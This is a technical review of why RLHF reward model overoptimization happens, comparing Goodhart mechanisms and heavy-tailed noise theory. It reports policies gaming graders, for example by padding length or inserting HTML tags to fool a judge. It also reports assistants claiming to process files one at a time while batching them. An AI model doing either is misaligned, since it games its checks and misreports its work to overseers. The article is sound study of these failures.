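# Which Goodhart mechanisms explain reward model overoptimization

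## The observed pattern and the four proposed mechanisms

Reward model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to score well on an automatic measure of quality. At first the score and the quality rise together, but later the score keeps rising while the quality levels off or drops. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't specify a cause. Four have been proposed: selection for noise, breakdown of the measure in unfamiliar conditions, reliance on features that accompany quality without producing it, and exploitation of the measure by the model being trained. These causes call for different remedies, but the same graph of score against quality is often compatible with several of them.

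### Optimizing against a reward model

The measure usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the important tools for deploying recent machine learning systems. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a response. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores of two responses $a$ and $b$ into a probability that a person prefers $a$:

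$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The procedure doesn't define quality, so any property of the text that helps predict which text people chose can influence the score.

Developers then optimize the policy, the language model they want to improve, against that score. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses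 more likely. After enough rounds, the policy may write responses it would almost never have written at the start.

Researchers commonly measure how far the policy has moved by the KL divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$ it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial policy is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Many developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward during reinforcement learning (a "KL penalty") to keep the policy near its starting point.

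The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy is often estimated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. For example, if a policy has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, selection can at most make the better output certain. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate for long answers, where the same text rarely appears twice in n draws.

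KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but not in which direction. A policy can move far without any change in reward, and reinforcement learning typically uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. KL is therefore a reasonable scale for comparing runs of one method, but it works poorly across methods.

### The rise and fall

Detecting overoptimization requires a second score that stands for true quality, called the gold reward. Human judgment would be the natural choice, but a smooth curve takes a great many judgments at many levels of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a large reward model in place of humans, both to label the training comparisons and to score the results. This costs less than human judgment and gives exact scores, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that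 it leaves out any gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want. Other experiments use a correctness check as the gold reward, such as running a program to see whether it works.

Typically, both rewards rise at first, the gold more slowly than the proxy (the score being optimized). The gold reward then slows, peaks and declines while the proxy keeps rising. Sometimes the gold reward only plateaus. Recent work still finds both forms. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), best-of-n selection by a learned checker improved true correctness up to a point and then badly degraded it, whereas selection by executing the answers kept improving it throughout. This indicates that the learned score caused the decline, rather than best-of-n selection itself. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the flat form in legal reasoning. A proxy built on surface features climbed steadily while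 the true reward hovered around zero, and the policy increased those features until it reached its output length limit.

Lambert explains that overoptimization is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at what the proxy measures, even on new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. Lambert adds that it is an open research question which errors in the reward model are responsible.

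### Four mechanisms

The standard list of four mechanisms comes from Scott Garrabrant's forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed into a more formal scheme in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They were thinking of regulators and schoolteachers as much as machine learning. For reward models, let V be the gold reward, U the proxy reward and X the error, so that U = V + X. Each mechanism is then a different explanation of why X is large where U is high.

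*Regressional Goodhart* treats X as noise, which in the simplest model is normally distributed and independent of V. A response can earn a high score by being good or by being overrated, and the top scorers in a large batch tend to be both, so their gold reward falls predictably short of their score. For example, a reward model might rate some answers half a point too high and others half a point too low because of which comparisons it happened to train on. Best-of-n will favour the overrated ones. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so "noise" here means that the error is unrelated to quality across responses.

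Garrabrant calls this form the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid. The response with the highest proxy reward is still the best bet; it is just not as good as it looks. (That reassurance depends on the noise. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, higher scores can go with lower quality at the very top, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows for this same additive model.)

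In *extremal Goodhart*, the relation between U and V holds in ordinary cases but fails in the region that optimization reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The first is that the learned relation may be an approximation that works only within the range of the data, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The second is that the world may change beyond some boundary, so that even a perfect fit inside the boundary doesn't predict what happens outside it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. A reward model trained on answers with zero to three citations might extrapolate and give an extremely high score to an answer with forty.

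A toy case in Garrabrant's post produces a full rise and fall from selection alone. U and V are correlated and normally distributed, each with mean zero, but only points inside a large ball around the origin are possible. As we draw more points and keep the one with the highest U, V also rises at first because of the correlation. With enough draws, though, the selected point is at the edge of the ball in the U direction, where V is back at zero because the boundary, rather than the correlation, now determines its value.

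*Causal Goodhart* occurs when U and V are correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause, and the optimizer intervenes to raise U in a way that doesn't change V. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Garrabrant wrote in the original post that he could not think of a good example from AI, but *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since simulated one with a reward model. In the simulation, a hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality of a response's content and its length, while people's preferences depend only on content. The reward model gets the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content. Length therefore carries information about content that the noisy measurement lacks, so the fitted reward model gives length positive weight,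 and a policy can increase its reward by padding responses. Length would get no weight if content were measured perfectly, so the causal error in this example results from measurement noise.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent with its own goal, such as an aspiring player who lies to scouts about his height. In the formal version, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts so that high values of that metric coincide with the agent's goal. In RLHF, the policy is the obvious candidate for this agent, but researchers disagree about how much agency it must have for the label to apply.

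In its weak sense, adversarial Goodhart requires only that training find inputs that fool the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a clear example. A policy was trained on grade-school mathematics, with a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and graded correctness from 1 to 5. With no restraint on training, the policy soon began adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge, and trial and error is enough to explain how it learned to do so.

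In the strong sense of "adversarial", the policy has some model of its grader and acts on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that come to treat the evaluator as an object to be gamed, separate from the task. Gao and colleagues meant this sense when they set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because they judged that their models were not powerful enough for it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent that shifts effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation covers and one that spends effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. Its claims about the second kind of agent are conjectures, and the distinction is slightly different, since a policy could drift into writing hard-to-grade answers without representing the grader at all. The two senses of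 "adversarial" need different evidence, because a nonsense string that gets a high score proves that the reward model has a flaw but is not evidence of what the policy knows.

### The case of answer length

Suppose that after heavy optimization, a policy's answers are three times as long as before, the proxy reward is up, and the gold reward is well below its peak. Any of the four mechanisms might explain this pattern.

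Perhaps some answers are long by chance and the reward model scores them slightly higher, so selecting for high scores favours long answers. That is regressional Goodhart, though with ordinary light-tailed noise the gold reward should still rise slowly, so its decline would need another cause. The failure is extremal if longer answers really were better across the range in the training data, say from fifty to four hundred words, but are no longer better at twelve hundred. It is causal if well-informed answers tend to be both good and long, and the policy has learned to write long answers without being informed. Finally, training may have produced one peculiar kind of length, such as a closing paragraph repeated eight times, that the reward model scores absurdly high. That would be adversarial in the weak sense. It would be adversarial in the strong sense if the policy had learned that the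 reward model gives long answers higher scores and padded its answers for that reason.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. But length is only partly a misleading feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls a feature causally spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features. Length doesn't meet that definition, because a longer answer can be better simply for being more complete. The rest of its apparent effect comes through features like hedging and flattery. A reward model that gave no credit for length would therefore undervalue some answers whose length is justified.

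### How authors use the labels

The names have changed meaning, "regressional" most of all. Manheim and Garrabrant use it only for selection on noise. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) defines it as a correlation that holds on the training distribution and degrades under optimization pressure, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. The paper uses "extremal" to mean that more optimization makes things worse past some threshold. That definition describes the shape of the curve, so a peak followed by a decline counts as extremal whatever caused it, and observing one can't be evidence for any particular mechanism.

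*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies assistants that promise to open fifty files one at a time and then process them all in a single batch. It attributes this partly to training that rewards the text of a reply without observing the behaviour behind it, and labels the problem "regressional Goodhart". But the error doesn't come from noise. The reward systematically omits the behaviour that matters, so averaging would not correct it. Causal Goodhart is arguably a better fit, because the policy raises its score by changing what it says without changing what it does. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reduces the four mechanisms to two, harmless drift of the proxy and optimization that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal.

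A more consequential disagreement is over the meaning of "causal". Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect it to behave much the same in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it requires an intervention. If a regulator overlooks a shared cause but only selects among existing cases, they count the result as regressional or extremal. By the test in Garrabrant's post, causal Goodhart disappears when you sample a case with a high proxy value instead of producing one. Best-of-n only selects, so by that rule it cannot produce causal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning can, but the boundary is less firm than this suggests. The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the starting policy with each response reweighted by $e^{U/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and that is formally a kind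 of selection too. In practice the two methods differ in what gets selected, because training can make padding without substance common, although it is rare among the starting policy's answers.

A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects to the scheme itself, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and refers to agents, while the other categories refer to statistics. Wang and colleagues sort failures by what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment. This is useful for cataloguing incidents but doesn't help much in deciding which mechanisms explain overoptimization, because a surface feature such as length can mislead through any of the mechanisms above.

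### Predictions that could separate the mechanisms

Some of this confusion arises because the categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, and their adversarial cases work through the other three, since an agent can exploit noise, push into extreme regions or manipulate causes. Even the division between noise and structural error depends partly on prior assumptions. They count an overlooked influence on the score as extra regressional Goodhart if it is distributed like the error already assumed, and as extremal Goodhart otherwise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, which is helpful if one knows where the training data ended.

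Naming a mechanism therefore explains little by itself. To attribute a case of overoptimization to one mechanism rather than another, a study has to find something on which the two predict different results. The definitions suggest the rough expectations below, and several of the remedies come from Garrabrant's post.

| Mechanism | Gold reward as the proxy reward climbs | More comparisons of the same kind | Larger reward model | Most promising remedy |
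|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, light-tailed noise | Keeps rising, by less than the proxy | Gap narrows | Gap narrows | A less noisy score, for example an average of models with independent errors |
| Extremal | Follows the proxy, then flattens or falls outside the familiar range | Little change | Later peak, if the model extrapolates better | Comparisons between the policy's own new responses; stopping early |
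| Causal | Flattens once the feature grows without its usual cause; falls if the feature does harm | Little change, since the correlation is in the data | Little change | Comparisons that vary the feature and hold the content fixed |
| Adversarial, weak sense | Drops when training finds a fooling pattern, at a point that may vary between runs | Little change | Fewer holes, perhaps | Training the reward model on the fooling responses |
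| Adversarial, strong sense | Depends on what the policy knows about its grader | Little change | Little change while the policy can still predict the grader | Hiding the grader from the policy |

Some of these predictions distinguish between the mechanisms much better than others. A decline in gold reward rules out light-tailed independent noise as the only cause, but it doesn't help us choose among the remaining candidates. Early stopping is similar. Under pure regressional Goodhart it only loses gold reward, but it should limit the damage from nearly everything else. A larger reward model should help against noise and may well help against poor extrapolation, so an improvement from using one is weak evidence for either.

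New data gives a sharper comparison, provided the experimenter holds the quantity constant. If the problem is noise, a thousand new comparisons between ordinary responses should improve the reward model about as much as a thousand between responses from the optimized policy. If the problem is extremal, comparisons from the optimized policy should help far more. They should also help more if the problem is causal, because the optimized policy's padded answers are longer without having more substance. To distinguish a causal problem from an extremal one, the experimenter can pad an answer from one hundred words to two hundred, well inside the range of the training data, without adding any content. A causal error will already raise the score at that length, while an extremal error should not appear until the answer is longer than anything the reward model saw in training.

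## Theory: what independent noise in the reward predicts

The simplest of the four explanations, and the easiest to work out mathematically, is that optimization selects for noise. Suppose the error $X$ in the proxy reward $U = V + X$ is independent of the gold reward $V$. Then, among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, the reward model overrates good responses as often, and by as much, as poor ones. Real reward models probably don't behave this way, but the assumption gives definite predictions, so a curve that contradicts them is evidence for some other mechanism.

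### Normally distributed noise

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are both normally distributed. Optimization favours responses with high $U$, so we want to know what $V$ to expect at a given $U$. For jointly normal variables the answer is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of $V$ and $U$ divided by the variance of $U$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the covariance of $V$ with $V + X$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(V)$, and the variance of $U$ is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

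$$E[V \mid U = u] = E[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\bigl(u - E[V] - E[X]\bigr)$$

Suppose both means are zero, the variance of $V$ is 1 and the variance of $X$ is 0.25. The slope is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. A response with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6. At a proxy reward of 6, these double to 4.8 and 1.2. The expected error grows in proportion to the proxy reward, but the expected gold reward also keeps rising.

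With the same variances, best-of-10 selects a response with an average proxy reward of about 1.7 and an average gold reward of about 1.4. For best-of-1,000, the figures are 3.6 and 2.9. A perfect reward model would reach an average gold reward of 3.2 with the same thousand draws, so the noise removes about a tenth of the possible gain. More noise makes the line flatter but can't turn it downward. If the noise had four times the variance of the gold reward, the slope would still be positive, at 0.2.

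Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the noise has a different shape but stays within a narrow range. They conclude that if this were the only kind of Goodhart effect, the gold reward would always increase with the proxy reward. In their experiments, the gold reward fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or another mechanism was at work. The first explanation is possible because some noise distributions do produce a decline.

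Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which ones. They start from the calibration curve $Q(u)$, the average gold reward of responses at rank $u$ of the proxy reward, where $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scored to 1 for the highest. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve:

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$, so best-of-n with a large n depends almost entirely on the top-ranked responses. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. A decline under best-of-n therefore requires a range of ranks where higher-ranked responses are worse on average.

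With independent noise, the calibration curve never falls if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, Laplace and logistic errors. This holds for any distribution of the gold reward. For any other smooth error density, the curve falls somewhere for at least one distribution of the gold reward with only two possible values.

This condition is stricter than having a light tail. Suppose that $V$ is normal with variance 1 and that the reward model adds ten points to one response in a hundred, chosen at random. The error is bounded, so it has no tail. With 25 draws, there is usually no boosted response, so best-of-n selects on quality alone, and the average gold reward is about 1.5. With 250 draws, there are usually one or more boosted responses, which outscore the others regardless of quality, and the average falls to about 0.8. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n can choose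 among about ten boosted responses, and the average is back at 1.5 and rising. Light-tailed independent noise can therefore cause a temporary dip if it consists of rare, large errors like these, but a lasting decline requires a heavy tail.

### Heavy tails and vanishing KL divergence

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal distributions qualify. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

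Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. The new policy behaves like the starting policy, except that it produces responses scoring above $t$ with total probability $c/t$. Each of these responses scores at least $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average. For large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

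The logarithm measures how much more common the extreme responses have become, and the factor $c/t$ is how often the policy produces one. With a heavy tail, $-\log P(U > t)$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the expression goes to zero as $t$ increases.

For example, let $P(U > t) = t^{-3}$ and aim for a gain of at least 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces an extreme response one time in 100, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000, it produces one only once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, $P(U > t) = e^{-t}$, the same construction would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, because $-\log P(U > t)$ grows in proportion to $t$ while the required frequency of extreme responses falls in proportion to $1/t$.

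The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can, in principle, give any probabilities to the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues combine it with a theorem that if $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero must have an average gold reward near that of the starting policy. So there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and about the same gold reward as the starting policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Such a policy would be hard to recognize from samples because nearly all of its responses are ordinary.

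None of this requires the error to be independent of quality. But the theorems only establish that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, so the gold reward could grow too. They are more worried about setups that adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. With the divergence fixed, the policy can raise its proxy reward by making its rare extreme responses more extreme and offset this by letting the quality of the others fall. Strictly, the reward can't be heavy-tailed for a model with a limited context window, because the model can produce only finitely many texts. The theorems still matter if a heavy-tailed distribution describes the errors well over the range that optimization reaches.

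For independent errors, Kwa and colleagues also analyse a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$ and then raises $t$. Consider two responses that just pass, one with a gold reward of 1 and the other with 2. The worse response needs an error of $t - 1$ and the better one an error of $t - 2$. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, then as $t$ rises the larger error becomes vastly rarer than the smaller one. The survivors are increasingly good, and if quality has no upper limit, neither does their average gold reward. In a heavy tail the two errors are almost equally likely when $t$ is large. Passing the threshold is then evidence of a huge error and of hardly anything else, and the average gold reward returns to its starting value. (This requires the tail of $V$ to be sufficiently lighter than that of $X$.)

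### Synthetic demonstrations

Those results are about limits, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials. They drew the gold reward from a normal or a Student-t distribution with a standard deviation of 2. They drew the error independently from one of five distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 when that was finite. The correlation between proxy and gold was about 0.89, which would be very good for a reward model.

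With normal errors, the gold reward rose over the whole range of n. With Student-t or log-normal errors, it rose and then fell. The fall began at an n between 100 and 1,000 in five of the six combinations, and only near the end of the range in the sixth, where the gold reward was itself fairly heavy-tailed. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that their variance is infinite, the gold reward never rose significantly above zero.

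So noise unrelated to the content of the responses can produce a peak followed by a decline, the usual sign of overoptimization. This simulation has no misleading features, no unfamiliar region and no policy to exploit anything.

Kwa and colleagues also ran PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They used an ordinary reward model as the gold reward and made the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically toward a fixed target, and the rewards weren't clipped. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat more "the"s than usual. Later, its responses were full of them and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

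The PPO run demonstrates heavy tails but not independent noise, since the error was a function of the text, and text stuffed with "the" is bad. Beyond the theorems, the run shows that PPO can find a heavy tail if there is one, and that aiming for a modest KL divergence may not stop it.

### Three outcomes when quality is bounded

In many experiments the gold reward has a maximum. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem is either correct or not. Gui and colleagues show that if the gold reward is bounded and the errors are independent, the outcome of best-of-n as n grows depends only on $\lambda_*$, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls in the tail.

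The reason is again a comparison of explanations. A response with an extremely high score must have a large error, but each additional point of gold reward means that the error can be one point smaller, which makes the score $e^{\lambda_*}$ times more likely. Every level of quality therefore keeps its original share among the top-scoring responses, multiplied by $e^{\lambda_* V}$. The average gold reward at the very top is

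$$m(\lambda_*) = \frac{E[V e^{\lambda_* V}]}{E[e^{\lambda_* V}]}$$

This equals the starting average if $\lambda_*$ is zero and approaches the maximum as $\lambda_*$ goes to infinity. The table gives its values for a policy that answers half its questions correctly, with a gold reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Distribution of the error | $\lambda_*$ | Share correct as n grows | Limit |
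|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Infinite | Keeps rising, more and more slowly | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | Rises to a plateau | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 | Peaks at n = 11, then declines | 50% |

The Laplace distribution has an exactly exponential tail, so it lies on the border between the other two. Its plateau resembles the flat form of overoptimization. With Student-t errors, the gain peaks early but then falls slowly. With 3 degrees of freedom, reducing the remaining gain to a tenth eventually takes a thousand times as many draws, and with 30 it would take $10^{30}$ times as many.

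Gui and colleagues tested this in simulations with a uniformly distributed gold reward, n up to 512 and correlations between proxy and gold from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal errors, the gold reward rose steadily at every correlation. With Laplace errors, it never showed a decline that could be distinguished from chance. With Student-t errors, it showed a decline at all six correlations when the errors had 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually come back down.

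A better proxy delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the subsequent drop from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the gold reward. A later and higher peak with a larger reward model therefore does not prove that the model extrapolates better, because smaller heavy-tailed noise would produce the same change.

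A steady rise also can't exclude heavy-tailed noise. Gui and colleagues prove that mixing in any proportion of heavy-tailed errors, however small, eventually brings the gold reward back to its starting average. If the reward model makes such an error on one response in a million, the errors change the average gold reward of best-of-1,000 by at most a thousandth of the reward's range, which no ordinary experiment would detect. A rising curve can establish only that the heavy tail, if there is one, doesn't matter at the values of n tested.

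*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives the same three outcomes in a different way and names them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between measure and goal within the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to zero and further selection is useless, while under a "strong" one it becomes negative and further selection does harm.

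With a uniformly distributed goal and exponential errors, the correlation between measure and goal is zero beyond a certain point, and the goal levels off. With a normal goal and normal errors, the correlation approaches zero so slowly that the goal keeps improving. Power-law errors with a bounded goal produce the strong form, in which the goal rises, falls sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection. For this last case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

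They also show that the effect of the error's tail depends on the goal's tail. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top candidates approaches 1, and the measure works better the harder one selects. Results for bounded gold rewards, such as correctness, may therefore not apply to open-ended measures of quality.

They couldn't work out the case of log-normal errors. In their numerical results, which they treat with some caution, the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before. At least for a bounded goal, the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that any second rise must be temporary, because log-normal tails have a $\lambda_*$ of zero.

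### Noise cancels in the KL-regularized optimum

The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as mentioned earlier, reweights the starting policy's responses by $e^{U/\beta}$. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the same form for a policy with a fixed limit on its KL divergence. The average gold reward of this policy is

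$$\frac{E[V e^{\lambda (V + X)}]}{E[e^{\lambda (V + X)}]} = \frac{E[V e^{\lambda V}]\; E[e^{\lambda X}]}{E[e^{\lambda V}]\; E[e^{\lambda X}]} = \frac{E[V e^{\lambda V}]}{E[e^{\lambda V}]} = m(\lambda)$$

with all expectations under the starting policy. Independence allows us to split the expectations into factors, and the factor that contains the error then cancels. The gold reward is exactly what it would have been if the policy had optimized $V$ directly with the same penalty. Its slope as $\lambda$ increases is the variance of $V$ under the optimized policy. A variance can't be negative, so the gold reward can't fall as the penalty gets weaker.

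The noise does increase the KL divergence needed to reach a given gold reward. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 0.25, setting $\lambda$ to 2.4 gives an average gold reward of 2.4 and an average proxy reward of 3, at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. Without the noise, the same gold reward would require only 2.9 nats. Independent noise therefore stretches the curve of gold reward against KL divergence to the right but doesn't bend it down.

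The cancellation only works if $E[e^{\lambda X}]$ is finite. For a heavy-tailed error it is infinite at every positive $\lambda$, so the penalized problem has no optimum. Kwa and colleagues construct policies that exploit this. For Laplace errors with scale $b$ it is finite only while $\lambda$ is below $1/b$. As $\lambda$ approaches that limit, the gold reward approaches $m(1/b)$, the same plateau that best-of-n reaches. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold reward grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero, provided that $V$ is unbounded, the error is independent and both have light tails. The formula shows why, and also that "light" has to mean lighter than exponential here, because otherwise no optimum exists once the penalty is weak enough.

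Training runs don't reach the exact optimum, and heavy tails can cause harm before then. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty, using GRPO (a relative of PPO). They gave the proxy reward heavier tails by raising its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

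Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change how responses rank, so best-of-n would select the same responses before and after. Reinforcement learning is affected because it uses the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominate the policy's updates and cause abrupt, local changes that barely increase the KL penalty. They saw the same qualitative pattern when they instead added random noise from a Weibull distribution to the scores. The power transformation makes the error depend on quality, so the runs that used it don't test independent noise. But they suggest that a heavy-tailed reward can harm a policy by destabilizing its training, which is a different process from selection for overrated responses.

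### A fall below the starting level

In all of these cases, independent noise at worst returns the gold reward to its starting value in the limit. With best-of-n, the gold reward stays at or above that value for every n and any distribution of errors, however heavy the tail.

To see why, let $F(U)$ be the proportion of the starting policy's responses that score below $U$. A given response wins a best-of-n contest if the other $n - 1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $F(U)^{n-1}$. There are n draws that could win, so

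$$V_n = n\, E[V\, F(V + X)^{n-1}]$$

Now hold the error fixed at some value $x$. Because of independence, this doesn't change the distribution of $V$. The chance of winning, $F(V + x)^{n-1}$, can only increase with $V$, since for the same error a better response scores higher. A quantity and an increasing function of it can't have a negative covariance, so the expectation of their product is at least the product of their expectations. This is true at every $x$ and therefore also on average:

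$$V_n \;\ge\; n\, E[V]\; E[F(U)^{n-1}] = n\, E[V] \cdot \frac{1}{n} = E[V]$$

The last step holds because an average response has a $1/n$ chance of being the winner. So best-of-n with independent noise is never worse, on average, than a single random draw.

The argument applies to best-of-n and to any other method that reweights the starting policy's responses by an increasing function of the proxy reward. It covers keeping every response whose proxy reward is above a threshold, the exact KL-regularized optimum, and, when the noise is independent, the policies in the catastrophic Goodhart construction.

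Comparing the final gold reward with its starting level is a much sharper test than looking for a peak. If the gold reward peaks and then declines but stays above its starting level, heavy-tailed independent noise could explain the result, but so could every other mechanism. If it ends up below the starting level, independent noise can't be the whole explanation, and the reward model must be overrating bad responses more than good ones in the region that optimization selects. Errors that depend on the response can easily cause this.

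The test has to compare the gold reward with the starting policy's average over the same prompts, using enough prompts to rule out chance, because the guarantee is about averages. The test is also more conclusive for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Unstable updates in a PPO or GRPO run can damage the policy, and the gold reward may then fall below its starting level without selection contributing. A run that stops early may also end before the gold reward falls back to its starting level, even if the errors depend on the response.

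Some real reward models fail the test at best-of-n, with results that independent noise could not have produced, whatever its tail. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on existing sets of 32 responses per prompt, with correctness as the gold reward. On MBPP+, a collection of Python programming problems, the program that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. The drop was 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 points for the much larger Nemotron-340B.

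## Theory: what errors that depend on the response predict

When a reward model's errors depend on the response, as they must in the failures on MBPP+, light tails no longer keep the gold reward from falling. Even if the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, the gold reward can rise and then fall, even below its starting level.

### Noise confined to mediocre responses

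Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. The gold reward $V$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model therefore scores very good and very bad responses perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones.

About one response in 55 has a proxy reward above 4, but only one in 30,000 has a gold reward that high. Nearly all the high-scoring responses are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The average gold reward is about 0.91 at a proxy reward of 1.7, but only 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. Best-of-n needs few draws to reach these proxy rewards, so its average gold reward peaks at about 0.6 with six or seven draws and falls to about 0.35 with fifty.

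The limit of the average gold reward is 1, the top of the noisy band, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among mediocre responses, the better ones need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, and with normally distributed errors this advantage grows as the score rises. But the average recovers very slowly, and is still only 0.56 at a proxy reward of 10.

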